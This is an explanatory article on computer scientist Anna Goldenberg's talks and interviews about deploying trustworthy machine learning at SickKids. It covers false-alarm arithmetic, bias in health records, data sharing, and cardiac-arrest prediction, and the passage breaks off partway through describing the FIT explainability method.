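# Anna Goldenberg on trustworthy AI in hospitals: her talks and interviews

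## Who Anna Goldenberg is and what she has said in public

Anna Goldenberg is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and at the city's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids). She works on machine learning for medicine, where a *model* is a program that has learned from past patient records to predict something about a new patient. *Deployment* means putting a model into routine use, where its output can affect care. Since about 2018, much of her public speaking has been about why a model that does well on old records may still be unfit for use on a ward, and what its builders have to do about that from the start.

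Goldenberg told the magazine Toronto Life, in the interview *How SickKids' new AI expert is revolutionizing medicine*, "I'm a computer scientist, not a physician." She is a professor in two University of Toronto departments, Computer Science and Laboratory Medicine and Pathobiology, according to the website of her research group, Goldenberg Lab. At SickKids she is a senior scientist, holds the Varma Family Chair in Biomedical Informatics and Artificial Intelligence, and co-leads the SKAI Service, the unit that must assess each AI system before the hospital uses it. She also holds an AI chair at the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre that, according to UHN Foundation, aims to advance deep learning research and develop AI talent. The chair comes from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is supported by the federal government, Alberta and Québec. CIFAR appointed her in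 2019 and renewed the appointment in 2025, according to its page *Anna Goldenberg*.

Anna Goldenberg worked on genetics before she worked with data from hospital wards. She grew up in Voronezh, in southwestern Russia, and left in 1995 with her family as Jewish refugees, as she told The CJN in early 2019. After a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, she moved to Canada in 2008 and became a scientist at SickKids in 2011, according to the hospital's *Anna Goldenberg*. Her method, Similarity Network Fusion, uses networks of patients to combine different kinds of data about them, such as genetic measurements and scans. CIFAR credits it with better survival predictions in five cancers. A colleague then introduced her to Peter Laussen, the hospital's chief of critical care, whose team was storing the signals from 42 intensive-care beds and had about two trillion data points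 by January 2019. On January 15, 2019, SickKids announced her as the first holder of the Varma chair, which the entrepreneur Amar Varma had helped to fund with $1.75 million. In 2022 she received a joint tenured appointment in Computer Science and Laboratory Medicine, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *LMP appoints faculty in computational medicine* (2022).

### What survives of her talks and interviews

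Before the appointment, she spoke mostly to specialists. The Goldenberg Lab lists a July 2018 keynote on gene networks and a talk that September on interpreting deep learning, but it also lists a May keynote to the Parliamentary Health Caucus. Her appointment to the chair drew press coverage. Galang (2019), in *Toronto's SickKids announces first-of-its-kind artificial intelligence position*, summarised the Globe and Mail's article on the day of the announcement, and the University of Toronto reprinted her remarks from it. In April 2019, Toronto Life published its interview with her, and A.I. Meets World released *AI, MD* (2019), a podcast episode with her and the cancer researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains.

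Apart from Shea's interview, the main transcript of Goldenberg speaking is *Cardiac Arrest*, a SickKids Foundation podcast episode. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast SickKids VS* dates it to 21 May 2020. It needs to be read with some care because the foundation raises money for the hospital and the episode includes a donation appeal. Goldenberg also shares its twelve minutes with a donor, a narrator and Laussen, and the narrator makes several of the boldest claims.

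Several of Goldenberg's talks are on video. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Women in AI Speaker Series* includes one from October 2022, and her abstract for it is in the institute's *Designing machine learning for deployment in healthcare*. In spring 2023 she spoke at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *Anna Goldenberg* (2023) gives the date, and Class Central's *Time Series Machine Learning for Deployment in Healthcare* lists the chapters of a 59-minute recording, including explainability, bias and real-time evaluation. A video index, *how deep learning can predict cardiac arrest*, lists recordings of the Broad talk and of "AI: a threat or a panacea?", which she gave at a TEDx evening at a Toronto mathematics centre. The abstract for the TEDx talk is in the Fields Institute's *Intersections*.

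For other talks, there is at most an abstract. She wrote abstracts for *Advances and Challenges of AI in Healthcare* (Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto, 2019) and *Developing and deploying time series models in healthcare* (Pioneer Centre for AI, 2023). *Anna Goldenberg Talk* (Goldenberg, 2019) only lists her talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Anna Goldenberg* (Vector Institute) is a speaker biography for the Remarkable 2024 conference, and *Machine learning for healthcare deployment* (University of Toronto, 2026) gives only a title and biography for her most recent seminar.

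University of Toronto press officers have also quoted her on guidelines of which she was senior author (University of Toronto, 2019), and SickKids press officers have quoted her on the launch of the hospital's AI programme. BetaKit's *Families of Wes Hall, Patsy Anderson make $3-million donation to SickKids' AI initiative* (2026) dates that launch to March 2025. She also co-wrote a legal and ethical case study of cardiac arrest prediction for CIFAR, in *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023).

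Northern Lights, a podcast on Canadian women in technology, has an undated episode titled *Dr. Anna Goldenberg, Senior Scientist at SickKids & Assoc. Prof. at UT*. It probably dates from August 2022 or later, because the accompanying biography mentions her role in Laboratory Medicine. The University of Ottawa used the same biography of her, word for word, for an undated panel on medical AI and the law and for *AI in Healthcare*, its online conversation in December 2020, so the panel probably took place around that time.

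| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | Globe and Mail interview | Her appointment as chair | Article; remarks reprinted by University of Toronto |
| Early 2019 | Interview with The CJN | Her work and her life | Article with quotations |
| April 2019 | Toronto Life interview, by Shea | Her appointment; what AI can do | Edited questions and answers |
| 15 April 2019 | A.I. Meets World podcast | AI in diagnosis, surgery and cancer care | Audio (29 minutes), summary |
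| 21 August 2019 | Press statement, University of Toronto | Guidelines for machine learning in health care | Written quotation |
| 19 November 2019 | Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto | "Advances and Challenges of AI in Healthcare" | Abstract |
| December 2019 | NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for health | Workshop theme: what makes medicine different | Listing by Goldenberg |
| 2019–20, day unknown | TEDxUofT Salon, Fields Institute | "AI: a threat or a panacea?" | Recording (13 minutes), abstract |
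| 21 May 2020 | SickKids Foundation podcast | Predicting cardiac arrest | Audio, full transcript |
| 7 December 2020 | Conversation with the law professor Colleen Flood, University of Ottawa | Bias, privacy, safety, liability | Summary; the organisers planned a recording |
| About 2020 | Panel on medical AI, University of Ottawa | Liability, consent, discrimination, explainability | Summary |
| 25 October 2022 | Schwartz Reisman Institute | "Designing machine learning for deployment in healthcare" | Recording, abstract |
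| 10 April 2023 | Broad Institute colloquium, Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center | "Time series ML for deployment in healthcare" | Recording (59 minutes) |
| 28 June 2023 | Copenhagen seminar, Pioneer Centre for AI | "Developing and deploying time series models in healthcare" | Abstract |
| 2024 | Remarkable conference, Vector Institute | No session title | Speaker biography |
| March 2025 | Press statement, SickKids | Launch of the hospital's AI programme | Written quotation |
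| 25 March 2026 | Department seminar, University of Toronto | "Machine learning for healthcare deployment: what works and what doesn't (yet)" | Title, speaker biography |
| 2022 or later | Northern Lights podcast | Her career and research | Audio, summary |
| Undated | Ted Rogers Centre talk | Predicting cardiac arrest with deep learning | Recording (16 minutes) |

In 2019, Goldenberg was explaining to general audiences what AI can and cannot do. From 2022, nearly every talk title includes the word "deployment" or "deploying". The latest recording with a firm date is the Broad colloquium of April 2023. Of all her talks, the 2026 seminar has the title that most directly addresses what works, but there is no public account of what she said on that question.

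### The basic terms, on one ward

In a made-up example, an intensive care ward treats 1,000 children a year, and 20 of them have their hearts stop. The ward uses an *early-warning system*, a model that monitors a patient's data and raises an alert before a dangerous event. It flags 14 of those 20 children, and also 98 of the 980 whose hearts never stop.

**Sensitivity** = true alerts / (true alerts + missed events) = 14 / (14 + 6) = 70%

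**Positive predictive value** = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 14 / (14 + 98) = 12.5%

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's alerts that are correct. It matters most to the nurse, who on this ward answers eight alerts for every real emergency.

An overall figure can hide *bias*, systematic error that makes a model serve some groups of patients worse than others. Suppose the 20 arrests included 15 in older children, of which the model caught 12, and five in newborns, of which it caught two. Sensitivity is then 80% for older children and 40% for newborns, but still 70% overall. *Drift* is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in patients, treatments, equipment or record-keeping since the model was trained. If the ward buys monitors that smooth the heart-rate signal differently, the jagged pattern that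 used to come before an arrest may disappear from the data, and the unchanged model then misses more arrests.

### Three shortcomings

SickKids lists three current shortcomings of medical AI on her profile page. The list very probably reflects her own view. Although the page refers to her in the third person, it opens with the same two sentences as her abstract for the Centre for Ethics talk, the first of which says that the promise of AI in healthcare "is taking time to materialize". The date of the list is less certain, but the newest publication on the page is from 2020.

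High error rates on rare critical events, such as cardiac arrest, come at the top. Rarity does much of the damage by itself. Write *s* for sensitivity, *p* for the share of patients who have the event, and *f* for the share of the other patients who set off a false alert. Then:

Positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

On the imaginary ward, *s* is 0.7, *f* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.02. If 200 children in 1,000 had arrests instead of 20, and *s* and *f* stayed the same, the model's positive predictive value would rise from 12.5% to about 64%. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since a program that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of the children but miss every arrest. The best-known number from Goldenberg's own project is a sensitivity, which also needs caution. In the 2020 podcast, Laussen, not Goldenberg, said that the team's algorithm could "potentially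 predict a cardiac arrest in 70 percent of cases" five minutes ahead. He gave no count of false alerts, so listeners cannot tell how often staff would run to a bed unnecessarily.

The list also includes poor *explainability*, which is how far a person can see which data led the model to a given prediction. According to SickKids, clinicians find it hard to act on a prediction that diverges from their intuition. Those are also the predictions worth having, because a model that always agrees with the doctor adds little. In the podcast, Laussen described the same problem between two clinicians. A resident phoned a senior colleague about a baby who was deteriorating after heart surgery, but she could not say why he was getting worse. The colleague did not believe her, nobody acted, and the baby went into cardiac arrest, though the team saved him.

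The last item is the effect of adopting imperfect models and the *feedback loop* of error that follows, in which a model's predictions alter the records on which it is later retrained. On the imaginary ward, the model could flag a child, and the staff could step in and prevent a cardiac arrest. The record would then show the warning signs with no arrest after them. If engineers retrained the model on a year of such records, it would learn that those signs are fairly harmless and would not flag the next child who showed them. False alerts also affect the records, because they lead to tests and drugs that the patient did not need and that later look like evidence of illness.

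SickKids does not present the list as complete, and it includes neither bias nor drift. The same page mentions difficulty getting access to data and expectations inflated by the media. In her 2022 abstract for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Goldenberg added ethical and legal obstacles. She wrote of "fundamentally unresolved" machine learning issues both there and in Copenhagen in 2023.

### What she hopes for

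Goldenberg has also spoken optimistically about AI in medicine. She told the Globe and Mail that by working in machine learning, "I can actually make a big difference in health care," though "it will take time". She told The CJN that she wants to replace trial and error in treatment with predictions of which treatment to give, when to stop it and when to start another. She told Shea that one short-term goal was to warn of cardiac arrest five minutes ahead, that it would soon be possible to tell whether someone is likely to get cancer, and that the benefits of sharing medical data strongly outweigh the concerns. When Shea suggested that AI might detect a cancer before it exists, she said "It's not magic" and explained that something has to be there for the algorithm to find.

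Nearly all of these quotations from her come from the first months of 2019, when the hospital was introducing her to the public and to donors. She expressed the same hope with more restraint for academic audiences. In 2022 she wrote that machine learning is "poised to become an important part of decision-making in healthcare", then immediately discussed the obstacles.

The firmest promise about timing came from the podcast's narrator, not from Goldenberg. The narrator said in 2020 that Goldenberg and Laussen aimed to have the cardiac arrest warning at the bedside in about two years, and that they could not introduce it until it was "accurate every single time". A model that catches 70% of arrests falls far short of that standard, and nothing in Goldenberg's list of shortcomings suggests that any model will meet it. Three years later, in her abstract for Copenhagen, she was still describing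 work meant to bring her lab "closer to deployment".

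## Choosing the problem, the team and the data

In August 2019, Goldenberg said that most machine learning tools for medicine were being built "in silos, away from the real-world clinical problems and settings" they would affect. Giroday (2019) quoted her in *Framework Stresses Responsible Machine Learning*, a University of Toronto article about "Do no harm", the guidelines of which Goldenberg is senior author. The article also quotes her co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi, who criticised researchers for presenting a model as a solution on its own and said that health care is a process in which patients, treatments and definitions of disease keep changing. The headline's warning that health care is not immune to "pernicious bias" comes from the guidelines, which have 13 authors.

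*Implementing AI in healthcare* (Drysdale, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on a symposium that SickKids and the Vector Institute held in October 2019, gives some support to the complaint about silos. It reports that only a small percentage of medical papers that mention AI also contain the word "deployment" or "implementation". This is a rough test, since a paper can address a real clinical need without using either word.

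### The "Do no harm" roadmap

Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg (2019), with ten co-authors, list seven steps for developing a medical machine learning tool, from choosing a problem to bringing the tool to market. They want the team to include clinicians, machine learning researchers, hospital managers, regulators, and the nurses, patients and families the tool will affect. The paper grew out of a 2018 workshop. It supports its recommendations with examples and does not test whether teams that follow the steps get better results.

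Researchers often choose a problem because labelled data for it already exist. In one popular benchmark, a model uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The best models score about 0.9 on the *area under the curve*, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But a model can reach that score by recognising patterns of end-of-life care, in which case it alerts staff to deaths they already expect.

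The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals had this problem with an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Almost 30% of its alerts were correct. Corey Chivers, a data scientist there, told the symposium that his team had compared six months in which staff did not see the alerts with six months in which they did. The only significant difference was in time to intensive-care admission. When an alert came, staff already suspected sepsis in most of the patients who were developing it, and no consistent treatment followed the alert. Chivers's team then wrote a one-sentence template for new projects that names the decision maker, the information, the action and the outcome that should improve.

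Once the team has chosen a problem, Wiens and colleagues ask it to find out how, when and why staff recorded each item in the data. Diagnosis codes are a common source of error because staff enter them after the visit, mainly for billing, and they may match the true diagnosis poorly. A model that relies on these codes may do well on old records and then fail on the ward, where nobody has entered them yet. The data must also have a consistent format across departments and represent the patients whom the model will serve. Otherwise the model may learn the habits of one department or doctor and lose accuracy when those habits change.

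Ethicists and social scientists join the project at the ethical step, before anyone builds the model. An algorithm that recommends surgery may favour the kind of people who could afford surgery in the past. Researchers can often infer from the rest of a record whether a patient smokes, but Wiens and colleagues ask whether it is ethical to do so when the patient declined to say. They raise the same question about HIV status.

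An evaluation is unreliable when information about the answer leaks into the test. Chest X-ray collections often hold several images of one patient, so a random split can put the same person in both the training data and the test data. In a subtler case, a model predicted the risk of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Clinicians reviewed the drugs it associated with high risk and found oral vancomycin, which treats the infection. Doctors had started treating patients they suspected were infected, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion. The researchers fixed this by training only on data up to two days before the diagnosis.

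A model with a good area under the curve can also produce mostly false alerts. Jenna Wiens told the symposium, in a session where Goldenberg was the discussant, that an infection model at the University of Michigan had an area under the curve of 0.82. With the threshold set to catch 95% of infections, its positive predictive value was 5.6%, so about 17 of every 18 alerts were false. Wiens said this rate would be unacceptable for assigning private rooms but might be acceptable for a non-invasive treatment.

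When researchers report results, they should say where the model applies and where it does not. Some variables that signalled a higher risk of infection at one hospital signalled a lower risk at another, so a hospital that copied a published formula could get some of its warnings backwards. Deployment begins with a trial in which the model runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. Without this trial, a team may discover the model's errors only after they have affected care. The trial is followed by a clinical study and continued monitoring.

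For the last step, reaching the market, developers need regulatory advice early, because a product without a clear path to approval may never reach patients. Under the US criteria the paper describes, software that processes signals from a monitoring device counts as a medical device. That would include a cardiac arrest model that reads heart signals, such as the one Goldenberg's team was developing.

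The Pennsylvania case is good evidence for the roadmap's advice on choosing a problem, because the model performed well but care hardly changed. Wiens and colleagues leave open the harder question of how much accuracy is enough for deployment.

### Four investments

At the same symposium, on 30 October 2019, Goldenberg told 166 clinicians, computer scientists, policy makers and administrators that projects would move faster with more investment in streamlined access to data, appropriate ethical guidelines, systems designed around the people who use them, and a clear path to deployment. The white paper reports this list without quoting her, but she is its last author, so it probably reflects what she meant.

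Other speakers described what happens without these things. Mark Sendak of Duke University said that in its first few years his unit could not finish projects within the 12 to 15 months of its pilot grants, mainly because it could not get clean data in time. He agreed with Goldenberg about ethical guidelines and said they should cover whether patients and clinicians know about a model and consent to it, as well as bias in past data and in future use. Duke's doctors were largely ignoring the standard alerts in their record software, so the unit sent its sepsis warnings to a remote team instead. The Michigan infection tool had taken more than three years, and its hospital-wide study had not yet begun.

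### How bias enters health records

Some bias comes from who contributes data. A family that lives far from a hospital, or cannot take time off work, leaves fewer records than a family that visits often, and a model learns most from the patients with the most records. Other bias comes from what staff measure. A blood test appears in the record only if someone ordered it, so the data reflect a clinician's judgement as well as the patient's condition. A third source is the *label*, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. Developers often use a stand-in for illness because illness is hard to measure directly.

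The best-known example of a bad stand-in comes from a study outside Goldenberg's own work, published five days before the symposium. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

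The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. As a prediction of cost, the score was fair: Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. As a measure of illness, it was badly skewed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. In symbols, where *R* is the score:

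average cost (Black, *R*) ≈ average cost (White, *R*)

average illness (Black, *R*) > average illness (White, *R*)

Both can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If one group receives less care for the same illness, its members have to be sicker for their care to cost as much. A simulation gave places above the threshold to sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

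Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. They looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
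| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, but this barely raised the share of Black patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the score alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

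The number of chronic conditions is itself an imperfect label, because patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. The researchers therefore checked laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The case supports the roadmap's advice to ask what purpose each piece of data serves. More records of the same kind would not have helped, since the algorithm already predicted cost accurately.

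Goldenberg, SickKids bioethicist Melissa McCradden and other colleagues proposed a way to handle such problems in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2020). They recommend that hospitals approach bias as they approach patient safety, by measuring its effects and reducing its potential to worsen inequality. On the imaginary ward described earlier, the hospital would record and correct the model's lower sensitivity for newborns as a hazard, much as it would a recurring medication error. Four of the same researchers, without Goldenberg, wrote about the ethical limits of purely algorithmic fixes in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*.

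*Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning* (2025) describes managing bias as "still a largely manual task" despite the checklists and software libraries now available. It reports on an event where clinicians and data specialists worked together to suggest where a medical dataset might be biased. Clinicians know where to look for bias, and analysts can test what they suspect. This is a practical argument for the mixed teams that Goldenberg and her co-authors wanted in 2019.

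### Do the benefits of sharing data outweigh the concerns?

Goldenberg made her boldest public claim about data in 2019, when she told Shea that the benefits of sharing medical data "strongly outweigh the concerns". Her reasons were that a great deal of data is already online, where anyone who really wants it will be able to get it, and that health care does not improve if nobody shares. This was a short answer in an edited magazine interview, and she did not estimate the size of the benefits or the risks.

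Her point about improvement is strong for rare events. The model on the imaginary ward caught 14 of 20 cardiac arrests. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 48% to 85%. If ten such wards pooled their data and the model caught 140 of 200 arrests, the interval would narrow to 63%–76%. Larger collections would also help with individual treatment. The American computing association CRA (2025) argues that even a system that only retrieved the diagnoses and outcomes of similar patients would be enormously valuable to clinicians.

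However, the calculation assumes the ten wards are alike, and hospitals often differ. At the symposium, Wiens advised sharing a method but training a separate model for each hospital, although she thought pooled data could help small hospitals with few cases.

Her other reason is weaker. Some personal data are already exposed, but that does not make it harmless to expose more, and few families have put a child's intensive-care record online. There are at least three objections to sharing such records:

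- Patients and parents provide information in order to get treatment, and may not have agreed to its use in building software. Young children cannot consent for themselves.
- Deleting names does not make a record anonymous if the remaining details fit only one person. A birth date, a neighbourhood and a rare heart defect may be enough to identify a child.
- A central collection gives intruders a single target, and a family cannot replace a leaked medical history as it would a bank card.

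These concerns are still current. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a review of AI systems that carry out medical tasks, found that 18 of its 58 sources raised privacy and security risks and 16 raised problems of autonomy, consent and trust. These figures do not measure how often patients are harmed.

One technical answer is to move the model and leave the records where they are. In *federated learning*, a coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the adjusted parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. The coordinator combines them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result out for another round:

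new parameters = sum over hospitals of (patients at that hospital / all patients) × that hospital's parameters

Goldenberg was working on this around the time of the interview. Her SickKids profile lists a 2019–2020 grant she led for "Federated Machine Learning to Automate Early Cancer Detection", but gives no results.

SickKids has since built AtriumDB, a platform that collects and analyses signals from bedside monitors. In a 2025 announcement, SickKids said that hospitals can use it to train, validate and deploy models "without exchanging raw patient data". The Sainte-Justine hospital in Montréal and ten other sites have the system. One of the first models to use the shared system detects a dangerous heart rhythm that clinicians often miss, and it was still in silent trials at the time of the announcement. The announcement does not mention Goldenberg and does not specify whether the hospitals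 use federated learning or pass finished models to one another.

Keeping records at each hospital reduces the risk of collecting them centrally, but it does not settle the question of consent, because a hospital that trains a model on a child's record is still using that record. It also does not guarantee privacy, since a model's parameters can sometimes reveal information about patients, especially when a hospital has only a few cases. Bias may become harder to find if no one can inspect all the records together. A federated version of the American spending algorithm would have had the same flaw if every hospital had used cost as the label. The University of Waterloo's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, and Artificial Intelligence in Health Data* similarly notes that many of the challenges with privacy tools are "not technical, but social".

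Goldenberg's claim is therefore most convincing for rare conditions, where a single hospital has too few cases, and for sharing under strict controls. She did not show that it holds for medical data in general.

### What the CIFAR task force recommended

A 17-member task force on AI for health, which CIFAR convened in September 2019 with Goldenberg as a member, took a fuller position on data. Its report, *Building a Learning Health System for Canadians* (2020), does not show which parts she wrote or argued for. Like her, the task force held that sharing too little data does harm. Canada's public health systems cover everyone, yet researchers struggle to get usable data from them, and the task force warned that scientists might leave because of "excessive privacy protection restrictions" in most provinces. It did not say how many projects those restrictions had stopped.

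The task force attached more conditions to sharing than Goldenberg did in her interview. It asked governments to pay for computing capacity and for large datasets that represent the relevant groups of patients. It accepted the use of population-wide records without individual consent, provided that identifying details are removed and ethical and scientific reviewers oversee the work. It also supported secure environments from which nobody can remove data, and long-running studies of people who have consented. It wanted every public collection to have controls that make unauthorised access traceable, and it wanted patients and the public to help set the terms. CIFAR reported strong public support for using health records to improve care and opposition to companies profiting from them, but it illustrated this with a British survey from 2014.

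The complaint about access continued after the report. *Mining Canada's Health Data*, a later paper from the Canadian think tank Public Policy Forum, still attributes the country's slow progress to "a culture of risk aversion".

The task force also expected Canada's universal health care to reduce bias from unequal access to treatment. The American spending case is a reason for caution, because every patient in that study had insurance and Black patients still generated lower costs than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes including transport, childcare, distrust and discrimination, none of which public insurance removes by itself.

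## Building a warning that clinicians will act on

Goldenberg's most frequent example is predicting cardiac arrest. In October 2022 she presented the project to a workshop of lawyers, ethicists and clinicians, and Nunnelley and colleagues summarised her talk. She began with a nine-year-old boy who broke his thigh bone while skiing. A clot formed during surgery, his heart stopped, and the arrest damaged his brain. She put the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest at about 14% overall and 36% in hospital, and said her team therefore wanted to prevent arrests, which requires advance warning.

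### The data and the neural network

The intensive care unit at SickKids admits about 2,400 patients a year. Laussen told SickKids Foundation in the 2020 podcast that its monitors produce some 200,000 bytes of data every second, and that a waveform stays on the screen for ten seconds. Staff cannot follow that many signals at once or see how they change together over hours.

*Prediction of Cardiac Arrest from Physiological Signals in the Pediatric ICU* (Tonekaboni, Mazwi and colleagues, 2018), with Goldenberg as last author, describes the team's first model. It is a neural network, a model made of many simple calculations that a computer adjusts until the results fit past cases. One part, a convolutional network, slides small pattern detectors along a signal, each responding to a particular shape, such as a sudden dip in heart rate. The other part, a long short-term memory network (LSTM),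 processes those patterns in order and stores information about earlier ones, so it can treat a dip differently if several others came before it. Because sensors often miss readings, the team trained a separate predictor for each of six signals and combined the predictors for whichever signals a patient had.

The paper measures success with the *F1 score*, which is high only when a model both catches most events and raises few false alerts:

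F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

Single signals scored between 0.61 and 0.83, and heart rate was the most useful. The combined model averaged 0.83 on data the team had kept out of training.

Neither of the project's two best-known figures appears in the paper's abstract. The warning time of five to fifteen minutes comes from AIhub's *NeurIPS* (2020), a summary of Goldenberg's December 2019 talk. Laussen said on the podcast that the system predicts 70% of arrests five minutes ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the published F1 score. At 70% sensitivity, F1 cannot exceed 0.82 even if every alert is correct, so Laussen was probably describing a different test or alert threshold.

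Five minutes' warning may be too short to prevent a cardiac arrest, but Goldenberg said in the podcast that even then "a team can be assembled", so that help is already at the bedside when the heart stops. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Minutes in Advance* describes another team's model, which is meant to give 10 to 15 minutes' notice. That team has not yet tested it in the background on current patients.

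### Why most alarms would be false

As an illustration, suppose a model checks 10,000 monitored periods, 10 of which end in an arrest. With 70% sensitivity, it catches seven arrests. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,990 periods, staff get about 500 false alerts, or 71 for every true one. For half of the alerts to be correct, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.07%.

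The critical care unit at Goldenberg's hospital has only about 100 arrests a year. She estimated at the workshop that a model assessing 30 beds every five minutes would raise approximately 30,000 false alarms in that time, about 82 a day. That is a false-alarm rate of only about 1%, because the model would make more than three million assessments a year. If it caught 70 of the 100 arrests, roughly one alert in 430 would be right. She warned that clinicians might start to ignore the system and then fail to act when the danger was real.

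The table compares these figures with those for two other models. One is the infection model that Jenna Wiens presented at the 2019 symposium. The other predicts sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead, and Google researchers presented it at the 2019 workshop where Goldenberg spoke.

| Model | Sensitivity | False alerts per true alert | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 70% | 71 | 1.4% |
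| SickKids arrest model, using Goldenberg's estimate | 70% (assumed) | about 430 | 0.2% |
| Michigan infection model | 95% | 17 | 5.6% |
| Google kidney model | 55.8% | 2 | 33% |

The kidney model has the lowest sensitivity of the four, but its alerts are by far the most likely to be correct, partly because kidney injury is common. According to AIhub, it contributes to a fifth of hospital admissions in the UK. As Drysdale and colleagues noted about the infection model, how many false alerts a hospital can tolerate also depends on what staff must do when one arrives. A resuscitation team cannot run to a bed 82 times a day, though a nurse can glance at a child many times a day.

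### From arrest to deterioration

Her team responded by widening the target from arrest to deterioration. Goldenberg told the 2022 workshop that the tool now gives a risk score for deterioration over a two-hour window, which physicians can use when deciding on treatment. More children deteriorate than have an arrest, which by itself raises the positive predictive value, and the two-hour window gives physicians more time to treat the cause. She also said that the tool would make mistakes and that the physicians working with her team knew this.

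The drawback is that hospital records do not mark deterioration as clearly as they mark an arrest. Goldenberg co-wrote *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022), which describes the newer model. The model reads ten signals over the past ten minutes and updates its estimate every minute. The team gives it an extra input that marks missing readings, because an estimate used to fill a gap should not count as a real measurement. But the team still trained the model on arrests, as a stand-in for deterioration in general.

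This makes false alarms hard to count, because some apparent errors may be correct warnings of arrests that the staff then prevented. But anyone could use the same argument to excuse a poor model by calling its false alarms prevented emergencies. The team planned to tell the two apart by asking clinicians to judge patients' risk at the bedside during a six-month silent trial, in which the model's output would not affect care.

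SickKids' undated page *Predicting Cardiopulmonary Arrest In Critically Ill Children* says the model "is being deployed in a silent trial". The page gives no results, and it is unclear whether the model has since entered routine care.

### What ten clinicians asked for

According to AIhub's summary of the 2019 talk, clinicians at SickKids were excited about the first model, but they and the team wanted more checks before deploying it. The team therefore asked clinicians what they needed from such a tool. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), with Goldenberg as last author, reports their answers.

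The study consisted of interviews with ten clinicians at SickKids, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were residents. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a hypothetical case. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

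The clinicians accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, provided they could tell where it fell short and why, for instance because it had no access to part of a patient's history. They also wanted to know which measurements had driven the prediction for each patient, so that they could compare the basis for the prediction with their own reasoning. In intensive care, they wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the alert. AIhub's account of the talk describes this as seeing when the patient first started to deteriorate.

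Sensitivity and similar figures mattered to clinicians when they first considered a tool, but after that they relied on whether it was repeatedly right about their own patients. Many worried about alarm fatigue, and some suggested showing an alert only when the model was very certain. That would cut false alarms but also suppress warnings of some real arrests. Researchers like to explain predictions with examples of similar past patients, but these did not appeal to clinicians in settings where they had little time.

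Ten people are enough to discover what matters to some clinicians but not to show how common those views are. The team chose people who already knew about machine learning, and many knew it reasonably well or took part in research on it. They were also reacting to imagined alerts, and clinicians who face repeated false alarms at work might be less patient with an imperfect model.

Even so, the clinicians' standard is attainable, because a hospital can measure how often a model is wrong and for which patients, and tell the staff. The podcast narrator's standard of "every single time" is not attainable. A model can catch every arrest by sounding an alarm constantly, or avoid every false alarm by never sounding one, but no known model does both.

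### How the counterfactual method scores each measurement

After the interviews, Goldenberg's team began work on what AIhub calls a "feed forward counterfactual" model. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened if something had been different, in this case what the model would have predicted if it had seen only some of the new measurements. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind called FIT (Feature Importance in Time). Goldenberg is again the last author.

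FIT works on any model that updates its prediction as new data arrive. To score a child's heart rate at 2:10 a.m., it goes through these steps:

1. A second model, the generator, learns from past records how measurements usually change, so that it can produce realistic values for the next moment.
2. FIT takes the main model's prediction just before 2:10 and its prediction once all the 2:10 measurements are in. The difference is the shift to explain.
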